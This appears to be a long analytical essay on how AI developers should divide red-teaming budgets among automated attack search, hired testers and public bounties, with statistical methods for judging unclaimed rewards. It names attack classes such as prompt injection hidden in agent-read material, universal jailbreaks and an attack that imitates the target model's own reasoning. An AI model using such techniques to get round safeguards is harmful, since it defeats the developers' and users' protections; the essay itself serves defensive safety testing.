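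Success per attempt is the least useful measure for comparing people with machines. People think before they type, whereas a program can send hundreds of poor attempts for a few dollars. A low success rate might mean that the attacker is weak or only that attempts are cheap. The measure also makes a crowd look worse as more beginners join, even if its experts find as much as before.

The right measure depends on what the developer is buying. A developer choosing between one hired tester and one run of an automated search should compare their individual results. A public bounty buys the combined results of everyone who takes part, so the developer should look at those instead. Combined results are also a better guide to what attackers could do, because many attackers can try and only one has to succeed.

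Ideally, a comparison would give people and machines the same budget. None of these studies did, although the penetration test comes closest because it gives hourly costs for both. In the example above, a fair comparison might set ten people against one run or 1,000 runs, depending on what the people and the runs cost. FAR.AI's estimate of $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 doesn't allow a comparison either, because it covers only machines.

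### Whether people and machines find different failures

A developer also needs to know how many of the same failures people and machines find, which their success rates don't show. Suppose people find 20 failures in a model and an automated search finds 20. If 18 are the same, paying for both gives the developer 22 different failures, just two more than either would find alone. If only two are the same, it gets 38.

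For ordinary software, the longest records come from web browsers. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and Firefox both have internal security teams and also pay outside hunters. Research on the two programmes has found that outsiders and internal teams tend to find different types of flaw, so the bounties add to what the internal teams find. In *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2021) also found that the flaws attackers exploit in Chromium differ from those that either group reports. They suggest that shifting the focus of the search could improve security.

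The browser research also looked at how often a second person finds a flaw that somebody has already reported. An attacker is likely to find a flaw that several people have found independently, and an outside report is worth most when an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before the developer's staff did.

These results don't transfer directly to the choice between people and machines, because insiders and outsiders both use automated tools. They also differ in other ways, such as how much they know about the code and what their employers or the bounty rules encourage them to look for. The studies do show that two groups searching the same product can keep finding different bugs for years, and that using both groups doesn't guarantee finding the bugs attackers use.

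With AI models, the evidence is thinner and has changed quickly. When OpenAI published the 2024 work by Beutel and colleagues on more varied attacks, it wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. At that time, people were the obvious source of new ideas.

GPT-Red's results suggest that this difference has narrowed. An early version discovered an attack that imitates the target model's reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for its own. OpenAI calls this a new class of attack, but people in the Gray Swan contest in late 2025 had used the same idea in about 13,900 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the organisers identified. It isn't clear which came first, but people and the machine seem to have found the technique independently.

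OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks, then reran human attacks from the contest on it. None of them worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. This suggests that machines and people find at least some of the same weaknesses, since otherwise more of the human attacks should have still worked after the training.

This test is seriously limited, though, because the human attacks were several months old and written for weaker models. Nasr and colleagues had already shown how little one can conclude from such a test when they broke 12 defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect against fixed sets of old attacks. GPT-5.6 also went through other safety training, which may explain part of the result. A better test would give skilled people time to attack GPT-5.6 itself and see whether they find anything that GPT-Red doesn't.

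There are also a few signs of real differences. The October 2025 search failed on nine scenarios that at least one person in the contest solved. On one Crucible challenge, about half of the 33 users automated their attempts, and more than half of those succeeded, while nobody succeeded by hand. The agents in the penetration test struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface, so they would tend to miss flaws that a person could find by clicking through a program's screens.

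But people and the search can break different scenarios without finding different failures. If the search missed those nine scenarios because it lacked a technique that only people thought of, the developer needs people. The search might instead have tried the right technique and worded it badly, and then the developer could just run it again.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows whether people and machines find different attacks on AI models. It would need many people and many independent machine runs on the same model, with the same access and about the same total spending. The organisers would keep every successful attack, including duplicates, and ask judges to group the attacks by technique without knowing which came from machines. They could then count the techniques that only people found, that only machines found, and that both found. Repeating the machine runs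 matters as much as recruiting enough people, because otherwise a technique might look uniquely human just because one run missed it.

The evidence is thinnest for the most dangerous failures. Most of it concerns prompt injection or training challenges, and Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks. Attacks that unlock help with biological weapons may depend more on expert knowledge, both to write the request and to recognise a useful answer, so the overlap between the failures people and machines find could be quite different there.

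A developer with both a bounty and an automated search could measure how much their findings overlap on its own models, without waiting for such an experiment. Whenever a hunter reports a new technique, staff could check whether the search had already found it and, if not, whether a few more runs would. They would have to do those runs before using the report to improve the search, or the two sets of findings would no longer be independent.

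## Dividing a budget between machines, hired testers and bounties

Once a developer has rough figures for what each method costs and how much the findings overlap, it should divide its budget so that one more new severe failure would cost the same to find by any method it uses. Suppose the next failure would cost $20,000 to find by automated search and $34,000 through a bounty. If the developer moves $34,000 from the bounty to the search, it loses one failure and gains more than one. The search becomes more expensive as it finds more failures, so the developer should keep moving money until the next failure would cost the same by either method. If the first failure from some other method would cost more than that, the developer should spend nothing on it.

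The rule counts only failures that no other method has found, and it assumes they are about equally severe. If hunters tend to find failures twice as harmful, the developer should be willing to pay twice as much for each.

### A $500,000 example

Suppose a developer has $500,000 to spend (all the figures in this example are invented). If it spends x dollars on automated search, including the staff time to read what the search flags, the average number of severe failures it finds is:

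M(x) = 4 ln(1 + x/10,000)

The first $10,000 spent on machines yields about 2.8 failures. After the first few tens of thousands of dollars, each doubling of the total adds roughly another 2.8, much as in the fuzzing studies. A bounty finding costs $34,000, of which $25,000 is the reward and $9,000 is triage (60 reports at $150 each). The comparison assumes for now that hunters will supply as many findings as the developer can pay for, and that the machines have found none of them.

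Once the developer has spent x dollars on machines, the next dollar finds 4/(10,000 + x) of a failure, so one more failure costs (10,000 + x)/4 dollars. This cost starts at $2,500 and reaches $34,000 when x is $126,000, so the developer should spend $126,000 on machines and the remaining $374,000 on the bounty.

| How the developer spends $500,000 | Found by machines | Found by hunters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
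| All on machines | 15.7 | 0 | 15.7 |
| All on the bounty | 0 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| $126,000 on machines, $374,000 on the bounty | 10.4 | 11.0 | 21.4 |

A developer that compared average costs would choose badly here. If it spent everything on machines, each finding would cost about $31,800 on average, less than $34,000. But the last finding would cost about $127,500, and the developer would find 16 failures instead of 21.

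If half the findings the bounty pays for repeat failures the machines have already found, each new failure from the bounty would cost $68,000, because the developer pays for two findings to get one. With the same split, the total number of failures found would fall to 15.9, hardly better than machines alone. The developer should instead raise its spending on machines to $262,000, the point at which the next failure they find also costs $68,000. The machines would then find 13.2 failures and the bounty would add 3.5, for a total of about 17.

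### Which assumptions matter most

The overlap matters a great deal, and it is also the figure developers know least about. The example treats it as fixed at half, though in practice it would probably grow as the developer spent more on machines. The productivity of the search matters just as much:

| Change to the original example | Best spending on machines | Total findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | $126,000 | 21.4 |
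| Machines find half as many failures for the same money | $58,000 | 16.8 |
| Machines find twice as many failures for the same money | $262,000 | 33.4 |
| Hunters supply only five findings at a $25,000 reward | $330,000 | 19.1 |

In the last row, the developer leaves the reward unchanged. Raising it would attract more findings, but the developer would also pay more for the first five. If the elasticity is 0.2, as for ordinary bugs at Google, one more finding from hunters would cost about $159,000 including triage. Another finding from the machines would cost $85,000, so the developer should not raise the reward. If the elasticity is 1.34, as estimated for high-merit bugs, one more finding from hunters would cost about $53,000, and raising the reward would be cheaper than using the machines.

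The example also leaves out the fixed cost of running a bounty. When half the findings are repeats, the bounty adds only about one failure to what $500,000 of machine search would find. If the bounty's fixed costs were more than about $67,000, the developer would do better without it.

The exact split matters less than these assumptions. If the developer divided the $500,000 equally, it would find 20.4 failures in the original example, one fewer than with the best split. With the overlap, an equal split would find 16.7, practically the same as the best. A developer that can't estimate its costs well therefore loses little by starting near an equal split, provided both methods work reasonably well.

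It can then spend in instalments and move money towards whichever method has recently found new severe failures more cheaply. But it shouldn't react strongly to the results of a single instalment. A bounty that brings in an average of three severe findings a quarter will bring in one or none in about a fifth of quarters, just by chance.

### Running the machines first

The developer should run its automated search before it opens the bounty. In the example, the first failures cost about $2,500 each to find by machine, and hunters would charge $25,000 for the same ones. Many of the failures that machines find cheaply are also easy for hunters to find, so an early bounty would probably also attract many duplicate reports.

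After the search, the developer can refuse to pay hunters for failures the machines already found, but this may not save money. If half of all valid reports are still repeats, the developer checks two reports for each new failure but pays only one reward, so the cost of a new failure falls from $68,000 to $43,000. But hunters who don't know what the machines found will now get paid for only half of their valid reports. To keep their average income the same, the developer would have to double the reward to $50,000, which brings the cost back to $68,000.

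Excluding known failures therefore saves money only if hunters can avoid them. Fixing the failures before the bounty opens is best, since hunters can't report a technique that no longer works. If a fix will take months, the developer can describe the excluded techniques in general terms, such as "requests in cipher". It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list, as Gersbach and colleagues proposed for planted flaws, so that hunters could later check its rejections against the list.

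Fixing failures also leaves fewer for the machines to find. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red's attacks, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. More attempts by the same attacker would presumably find new failures slowly, so this is a good time to bring in people or a different kind of search.

When a hunter reports a new method, staff can turn it into an automated test by writing it as a template, trying it with other forbidden requests and in other languages, and rerunning it on every later model. The developer then pays for the method once and can keep testing for it at little cost. The developer should keep some of the variations out of training, because otherwise it can't tell whether the model has learned to resist the method or only the examples it was trained on.

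Tests that use a fixed message can't replace a search that adapts to the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour et al., 2026) describes two such tests on Beam, the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection, released in November 2026. Each test hid one fixed message in material that Beam read as an agent. The message got Beam to do what the attacker wanted in 3.1% of cases in one test and 3.6% in the other. But when Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could make up to 200 attempts on each prompt injection scenario and adjust them as it went, it succeeded in most scenarios. These results aren't directly comparable, because the fixed-message tests count attempts and the Shade test counts scenarios. Still, a developer that had run only the fixed message would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable its model was.

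### Hunters who run machines

If a reward is higher than the cost of finding a failure by machine, hunters can make money by running machines themselves.

Suppose the developer in the example opens its bounty without searching first, and hunters can search as well as it can. Searching is profitable for them until the next failure costs $25,000 to find. By then they have spent $90,000 and found about nine failures, and the developer has spent about $313,000 on rewards and triage. It could have found the same failures itself for $90,000. Real hunters would stop somewhat sooner, because they would repeat one another's work and some would report a failure after someone else had.

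If the developer has already spent $126,000 on its own search, a hunter with the same tools would have to spend about $34,000 to find each new failure. That is more than the $25,000 reward, so the hunter would lose money by copying the developer's search. A hunter whose tools cost half as much to run would still profit, but the developer would then be paying for a failure it couldn't have found as cheaply itself.

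Google has changed its rewards for software flaws with this problem in mind. In May 2026 it cut many Chrome rewards. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google's explanation that AI had made it much easier to explain a flaw's cause, propose a fix and find variants of known problems. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* reports that the new rewards favour classes of flaw that automated tools struggle to detect. Google will pay up to $1.5 million for a lasting takeover of a Pixel phone's security chip that doesn't require the owner to click anything, and up to $750,000 if the takeover doesn't last.

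Google seems to have had trouble setting the right reward for lower-paid flaws. In October it quadrupled the base reward for memory corruption flaws in Chrome to $2,000, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, so the reward must have been $500 after the cuts. These flaws can let an attacker tamper with a program's data. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, describes the increase as part of a shift towards complex memory flaws, so it may reflect new priorities as well as second thoughts about the cuts.

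If a bounty targets flaws that machines can't find, machines may soon become able to find them. Google paid the security company XBOW $250,000 for a full-chain Chrome exploit, a set of flaws that together let an attacker break out of the browser. XBOW's researchers had built it in six days with an OpenAI model, according to Cubbins (2026) in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*. By then Google was also using its own Gemini models to find, triage and patch flaws in Chrome, according to its *Stronger with every update* (2026).

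The payment to XBOW was probably still sensible. Six days of searching may have cost far less than $250,000, but Google's own search apparently hadn't found the exploit, and XBOW risked finding nothing. An outsider may also have a better model, a better way of using it or a different idea of where to look, and attackers can use the same models.

Buying machine search from outsiders can suit a small developer too. If building a search cost $90,000, a developer with $100,000 would have $10,000 left to run it and would find about 2.8 failures. Spending the $100,000 on a bounty instead would find about 2.9, and the developer wouldn't have to hire anyone to build the search. The comparison would change for the developer's second model, because the search would already exist.

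A developer can still discourage hunters from selling it the results of cheap searches. It can ask which tools they used and what the search cost them, and lower the reward for any kind of failure that ordinary tools now find easily. It should announce the lower reward in advance, since hunters who have already paid for the computing will otherwise feel cheated. It also needs rules about supervising AI agents. Gray Swan requires a person to operate each AI agent that entrants test, and Kahn reports that Gray Swan bars anyone caught ignoring an agent that does things it shouldn't.

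### When to pay by the hour

The same rule applies to hired testers. If a tester costs an illustrative $100 an hour and finds a new severe failure every 340 hours, each failure costs $34,000, the same as in the bounty. A tester who finds failures faster than that is cheaper than the bounty. The developer can't know beforehand how fast a tester will find them, so it makes sense to buy about 100 hours first and extend the contract if the work goes well.

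Hourly pay is also better, regardless of this comparison, when the other methods don't work properly, such as when the system is secret. Hunters can't attack a model that a developer hasn't announced, and the developer may not want strangers to know how its filters work. Testers who do know can go straight to the weakest part instead of wasting time looking for it. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's public contest uses only models with their safeguards in place. The company tests more sensitive versions, sometimes with no safeguards, in private contests for vetted people who sign nondisclosure agreements. Good researchers are reluctant to sign these agreements without guaranteed pay, which is another reason to pay for their time.

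Hired testers are also better suited than open bounties to dangerous subjects. An open bounty for help with biological weapons would encourage thousands of people to collect the information that the developer wants to keep from them. For child sexual abuse, the law restricts what anyone may test. Abdulhamid and colleagues tested only text, kept to topics that red teamers may legally cover, and had specialists in the field help write the prompts. A developer can train and supervise a small group of paid testers, and support them if the material distresses them, but it can do little of this for anonymous hunters.

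A contract can also specify how to handle dangerous results. Dreadnode's team tested Llama Scout and published the model's answers in full, including steps for making chemicals. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publication, and that the work was meant to raise awareness and demonstrate the research. Meta hadn't hired him, so it had no agreement with him about disclosure.

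The remaining failures are those that no grader can recognise. An automated search needs a score to improve on, and a bounty needs a rule for deciding who gets paid. Neither works well for a failure such as medical advice that sounds careful but leaves out the question a doctor would have asked. A developer can instead pay a doctor to talk to the model for a week and write down whatever seems wrong.

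Even simple judgements can be hard to agree on. Reflection had three people label each of 600 replies as an answer, a refusal, a request for clarification and so on. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.8 when Abdulhamid and colleagues stopped distinguishing refusals from replies that offered some other kind of help. The AI grader then matched the majority of the human labels 91.5% of the time. If people disagree this much about whether a model refused, hunters and developers will disagree far more about whether its advice was bad.

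Paid testers can help with this by working out what the failure is. Once the doctor has found 20 bad answers, the developer may be able to write a checklist that a grader can apply. The developer can then give the rest of the search to machines or offer a bounty for more examples.

### How developers combined the methods in 2026

Reflection gives the most detailed account of a full mix. Abdulhamid and colleagues describe the following work on Beam:

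| Method | Amount of work |
|---|---|
| Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker | Up to 200 attempts per scenario, on biology, chemistry, hacking, other harmful content and prompt injection |
| Paid testers from two outside firms, Handshake and Mercor | 1,500 hours |
| Reflection's own staff, helped by automated attackers in some areas | More than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours |
| Public prompt injection contest | Three weeks, with other AI companies as co-sponsors |

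The paid testers worked while Reflection was still developing Beam, and the company used the failures from earlier rounds in training. Gray Swan trained Shade partly on attacks that people had invented in its contests, so the machine search Reflection bought already drew on human ideas. But Shade's prompt injection attacker had been trained against Claude models, so Shade may have been less effective against Beam than a search built to attack Beam.

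Reflection spread its 1,500 hours across 13 subjects, from biological weapons to copyright, or about 115 hours each if divided evenly. At $100 an hour, the 1,500 hours would have cost $150,000. To match the bounty in the example, the testers would have needed to find between four and five new severe failures. Reflection says how much work each method involved, but not what each method cost or how many new failures it found, so outsiders can't tell whether the company divided its money well.

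OpenAI relies more on its own machines. It has used GPT-Red or earlier versions of it in training every main model since GPT-5.3, and Wallace and colleagues say the company will keep using human and third-party red teaming as well. Its bounties pay for narrower problems, such as universal jailbreaks for biology and attacks that turn an agent against its user. This is close to the order of work described above, although it is unclear from the public accounts whether OpenAI excludes GPT-Red's findings from its bounties.

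Google also asks people to report harmful or offensive replies through the feedback button in its products, without paying them a reward. According to Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier*, the button records details that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem, such as the model version and the user's context. Ordinary users will come across common failures anyway, so a developer has little reason to pay for reports of them. But they are unlikely to report a carefully built jailbreak, and someone using one to do harm won't report it either.

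Machine search doesn't seem to have reduced Google's overall spending on bug hunters. SecurityWeek reports that Google paid them a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even though some individual rewards would fall. Google made that forecast before it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products in October, so the final total may be lower. These figures cover software flaws, and no AI developer has published a comparable total for model failures.

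### Paying people when machines are cheaper

If machines get much cheaper or hunters much more expensive, the rule may imply that a developer should spend nothing on people. The developer might still want to pay people for other reasons, and the example roughly shows what that would cost.

Suppose the rule gives all $500,000 to machines, but the developer moves $100,000 of it to people. Even if those people found nothing, the developer would find only about 0.9 fewer failures, because machines find so little with the last $100,000 of a long search. If the search had not slowed down and the machines still found one failure for every $25,000, they would find four fewer, and the developer would need much stronger reasons to pay people.

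One reason to pay outsiders is independent scrutiny. A developer chooses the goals of its own search and builds or picks the grader, so the search will tend to miss whatever the developer hasn't thought of or would rather not know. An outsider can question those goals, like the participant at the OLMo event who noticed that the model card seemed to offer legal advice. But paying outsiders doesn't make them independent. If the developer decides what they may test and a secrecy agreement covers everything they find, the public learns no more than it would from the developer's own search. A developer that wants credit for outside scrutiny should publish at least a summary of the findings and let testers choose some of the targets.

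People may also supply ideas that make the machines better. If a $34,000 bounty finding reveals a new method, and automated tests based on it expose two more failures, the developer has paid little more than $11,000 for each of the three. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better than the agent he helped build at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of system with few known attacks. He has no obvious reason to play down what his agent can do. But nobody has formally compared it with experts, and GPT-Red's discovery of fake reasoning as an attack shows that machines can find new methods too. The case for paying people to supply new methods is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, and a developer should check its own records to see which methods came from people and which from machines.

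A developer also needs skilled testers to be available when its machines fail. Kahn reports Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, as saying that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer in the company's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's online community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people interested. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges between contests, training certificates, and a way for the best entrants to get paid testing work. It has a commercial interest in a large supply of testers, but so do its customers.

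No single developer has much reason to pay for this training, because the testers can go on to work for its rivals or independently. Developers can share the cost, as Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection did when they sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest. If they contributed equally, each paid $75,000, slightly more than the cost of two bounty findings in the example.

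## Judging what it means when nobody claims the reward

If a developer offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it for six months, the model may be very hard to jailbreak, few people may have tried, or somebody may have found a jailbreak and didn't report it. An unclaimed reward is good evidence that the model is hard to jailbreak only if the developer knows how hard people searched and whether they would have reported a success.

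### The reward as a measure of security

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. He took the idea from cryptography, where the company RSA had offered up to $200,000 for breaking its keys. On this view, a system that costs $1,000 to break can safely protect $100 from a thief who wants money. Schechter adds that this fails if the thief can reuse the attack ten or more times, which a universal jailbreak allows.

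Rewards can set both an upper and a lower limit on the estimated cost to break. If someone sells a company a flaw for $10,000, Schechter reasons that the cost to break was at most $10,000, because a criminal could have bought the flaw for the same price. Many hunters would refuse to sell to a criminal, but the price still shows roughly what a flaw costs. If the company offers $10,000 for every flaw and fixes each one until reports stop, he argues that the cost to break is now at least $10,000, because anyone who could find another flaw for less would already have done so for the profit.

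A fixed reward overpays for easy flaws, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising it over time. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, analysed this as an auction in which the price rises until a hunter accepts it. In his example, the reward starts at $100 and, judging by his arithmetic, rises by $1 an hour, reaching $436 after two weeks without a report. The next valid report earns the current amount, and the reward drops back to $100. A hunter who has found a flaw can wait for more money, but risks getting nothing if someone else reports it first. Maillart and colleagues point out that the starting reward and the rate of increase are hard to choose without knowing how much work a flaw takes to find or how many people are looking.

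The lower limit is the weaker of the two, because hunters have to decide whether to search before they know if there is anything to find. Suppose a thorough search costs $10,000, and a hunter sees a 15% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and reporting it first. A $50,000 reward is worth $7,500 on average to that hunter, who therefore doesn't search. If every hunter reasons this way, the reward stays unclaimed even if a determined attacker could break the model for $10,000.

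This problem is worst when rewards are low. An unclaimed $250 reward shows only that nobody thought the search was worth $250. Even $50,000 may not attract the best people, since they have other ways to earn money. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional security flaw.

A hunter who finds a flaw may also sell it or keep it instead of reporting it. Schechter expected most such flaws to reach the developer eventually, because a buyer who paid less than the reward could report the flaw for a profit. This argument holds only if the developer accepts anonymous reports, which the private AI bounties don't. Ozment notes that it also fails when a flaw sells for more than the reward or when the hunter would rather use the flaw.

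Selling a flaw isn't easy, though. Redmondmag's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007) describes how a researcher named Miller tried to sell two software flaws, one to the government for $50,000. He had trouble finding buyers, and in one case the software's maker fixed the flaw before he could complete the sale. People who find jailbreaks can more easily post them online, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says many already do this for fun.

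Ozment accepts that a popular product usually protects information worth far more than any reward. He thinks the reward is more useful for comparing products. If two AI developers offered the same sum for the same test, and hunters claimed one reward within a week but left the other unclaimed for a year, the model with the unclaimed reward would probably be harder to break. But the sum would still be a poor measure of safety against someone planning a biological attack, because that person isn't choosing between the attack and a cash prize.

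### How much an unclaimed reward should change the estimate

Let e be the probability, before the programme starts, that a universal jailbreak exists that skilled people could find. Let d be the chance that the programme would have produced a valid claim if one did exist. If nobody claims the reward, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of:

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)]

If 100 out of 200 models have such a jailbreak, a programme with a 60% chance of finding each one would expose 60 of them. The reward would go unclaimed for the other 40 and for the 100 models without a jailbreak, so 40 of the 140 models with unclaimed rewards, or 29%, would have a jailbreak. With a 10% chance of finding each one, the figure would be 90 out of 190, or 47%, only slightly below the original 50%.

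| Chance that the programme would have found the jailbreak | Probability that one exists, starting from 50% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 94% |
| 60% | 29% | 88% |
| 90% | 9% | 66% |

The number of hunters alone can explain the difference between a 10% and a 60% chance of discovery. If each hunter has an independent 5% chance of finding the jailbreak, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10% with two hunters and about 60% with 18. Some finders may also not report it. If a quarter would keep the jailbreak to themselves, a 60% chance of discovery becomes a 45% chance of a claim, and when nobody claims the reward, the probability that a jailbreak exists falls only to 35%.

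For current models, 95% is probably a better starting estimate than 50% for the chance that a universal jailbreak exists. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, says that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. With a 95% starting estimate, one is still more likely than not to exist even if a very good programme ends with the reward unclaimed. A more useful question is whether a skilled person could find one in, say, 100 hours. The starting probability for that may be much lower, and a bounty can test it.

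A developer could estimate d by planting failures, which Gersbach and colleagues proposed as an incentive for hunters. If it planted ten failures about as hard to find as the jailbreak it worries about, and hunters reported six, d would be roughly 60%. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The developer would also have to guess how hard an unknown jailbreak is to find, but the estimate would still be better than a number chosen with no evidence.

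### What a developer has to publish

Outsiders can't estimate d unless the developer tells them how many people took part and how many hours they worked. A list of 200 accepted applicants means little if most of them searched for only an afternoon. The developer should report how many people searched and how the hours were divided among them.

It should also publish the reward and what access people had. In tests of GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI let selected outside testers see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediately told them how its filters had classified each attempt. When people with this much help fail, that is stronger evidence than when people using the ordinary product fail. Ordinary access is closer to what most attackers have, but attackers may have more time.

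Rejected reports matter because some may be near misses. Suppose two models each have a bounty for a prompt that gets the model to answer five questions, and nobody claims either reward. The first bounty received no reports, while the second received 30 prompts that each got four questions answered. The second model is probably close to failing the test. A developer could publish the number of reports rejected for each reason and how many questions the model answered in the best attempt.

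Ozment advises against publishing the exact number of testers. If testers knew they had few competitors, they could agree to hold back their reports until the reward rose. He would publish an approximate number only when there were few testers, to attract more. This advice conflicts with the need to know how many people looked when judging an unclaimed reward, but a developer can avoid most of the problem by publishing the exact figures after a round closes. Testers also have less reason to wait when the reward is fixed.

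Ozment's proposals would also help collect these figures. Testers who registered in advance with a trusted third party would get a small benefit, such as a lower submission fee. The third party would also check the reports and hold the reward money. If an independent body did this for an AI bounty, it could confirm that the developer hadn't turned away a valid claim.

### Estimating what remains from repeated reports

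When a programme does receive valid reports, the pattern of duplicates gives some information about what hunters haven't found. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares software testing to a survey of insects in a rainforest. An ecologist who keeps catching species for the first time has probably missed many others. If nearly every catch belongs to a familiar species, few new ones are likely to turn up soon.

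The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be a new species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a bounty receives 100 valid reports, including duplicates, and eight of them describe flaws that nobody else reported, the next valid report has about an 8% chance of describing a new flaw. This is because if one of the 100 reports is picked at random, there is an 8% chance that its flaw doesn't appear among the other 99.

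Böhme tested such estimates on a fuzzer searching an image-processing program called libjpeg-turbo. The "species" were paths through the program's code. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up only once, so the next input had about a seven in a million chance of finding a new path. After 24 hours, the chance was below one in a million.

The time since the last discovery would have given the opposite impression, since it was about 18 minutes after 12 hours of testing but only 31 seconds after 24 hours. A developer should therefore be wary of treating the time since the last report as proof of how many flaws remain, even after a quiet month.

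A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many species remain. If f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, then approximately:

unseen species = f₁² / (2f₂)

If eight flaws have been reported once and four have been reported twice, about eight remain unseen, but this estimate is less dependable. Böhme's counts after 12 hours give an estimated total of about 6,370 paths, and the counts after 24 hours give about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, more than the second estimate.

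Bounties can also distort the Good-Turing estimate. If the developer fixes a flaw after the first report, nobody can report it again, so it still counts as a flaw found only once, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate therefore works best over a short period in which the model doesn't change. Copied reports make the estimate too low. If hunters using the same AI tool send in another 100 reports of flaws that already have duplicates, the estimate falls from 8% to 4%, even though nobody has searched anywhere new.

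If there are no valid reports, the developer can't divide by their number but can use the number of attempts instead. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), when testing has exposed no errors, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose one. Suppose hunters make 10,000 unsuccessful attempts, of which 300 use an approach that nobody else tried. The next attempt has about a 3% chance of using a new approach, and presumably a much smaller chance of working. But a model's replies are partly random, so an old approach could also succeed on a later attempt, which makes the upper limit less reliable for AI models than for ordinary programs.

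All these estimates apply only to the kind of search that produced the data. Böhme says this of his fuzzer, and FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks for two leading models likewise applies only to its own techniques. A search can also improve suddenly. After ten minutes, Böhme's fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and his method predicted that it would reach 71.7% after 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%, because the fuzzer builds new inputs from its earlier discoveries. Hunters also build on earlier discoveries, so one new trick may expose a whole group of failures.

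### Comparing two lists of failures

Capture-recapture, another method from ecology, uses the overlap between two independent searches. Suppose people find 40 failures in a model, machines find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The machines found 12 of the people's 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all the failures, their 30 failures imply a total of 100:

total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two searches found 58 different failures between them (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain unseen.

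The method assumes that machines are equally likely to find a failure whether or not people found it. That is doubtful when both use similar methods, or when some failures are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 failures, half of them easy and half hard. People find 35 of the easy ones and five of the hard ones, while machines find 27 easy and three hard. The totals are still 40 and 30, but now about 19 failures will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 63, so the developer would think that 12 failures remained to be found when there were 49.

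The formula can also overestimate the total if people and machines specialise in different failures. With only four in common, it gives a total of 300. The estimate will also be too high if staff miss overlap because they don't notice that two prompts use the same technique. A developer should therefore have the same people group both lists, using the same definition of a failure.

Both methods can miss severe failures. They count a rude reply and instructions for a weapon as one failure each, so a reassuring total may consist mostly of minor failures. A developer can estimate severe failures separately, but there may be too few for a usable estimate. If people find three, machines find two and none are the same, the capture-recapture formula divides by zero. And if only one hunter in 1,000 would find a particular jailbreak, a group of 50 has about a 95% chance of missing it, even if they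 all keep reporting the same easier failures.

### What AI bounties have reported so far

The six rewards from OpenAI's safety programme were small. The news site DIGIT counted two, averaging $500, within days of the public launch in March 2026. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, written between April and July, gives an average of $250 for the latest three months. That was the minimum payment, so the later findings were probably minor.

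It isn't clear how long the six rewards took, because the essay says the programme started in July 2025, whereas OpenAI announced its public launch in March 2026. Either way, the rate was far below that of OpenAI's security bounty. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws since April 2023, or about 12 a month. But that bounty covers a different and more familiar kind of flaw, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's models are safer than its software.

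The essay gives strong safeguards as the most likely explanation for the low number, but there is some reason to doubt this. OpenAI says that the UK AI Security Institute, working closely with OpenAI staff, produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, around the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. These were earlier products, and the testers had much better access than ordinary hunters. But the reports show that a few skilled people could find many more problems than the bounty later rewarded. The six rewards also provide no evidence about most jailbreaks, because the programme doesn't pay for them.

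OpenAI's biological bounties test jailbreaks, but the company doesn't seem to have published whether anyone has won a reward. The first, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT Agent, and later rounds covered GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Without a result or the number of people who took part, outsiders should hardly change their estimates of how hard the models are to jailbreak. They can't assume that the rewards went unclaimed, since the nondisclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covers the results.

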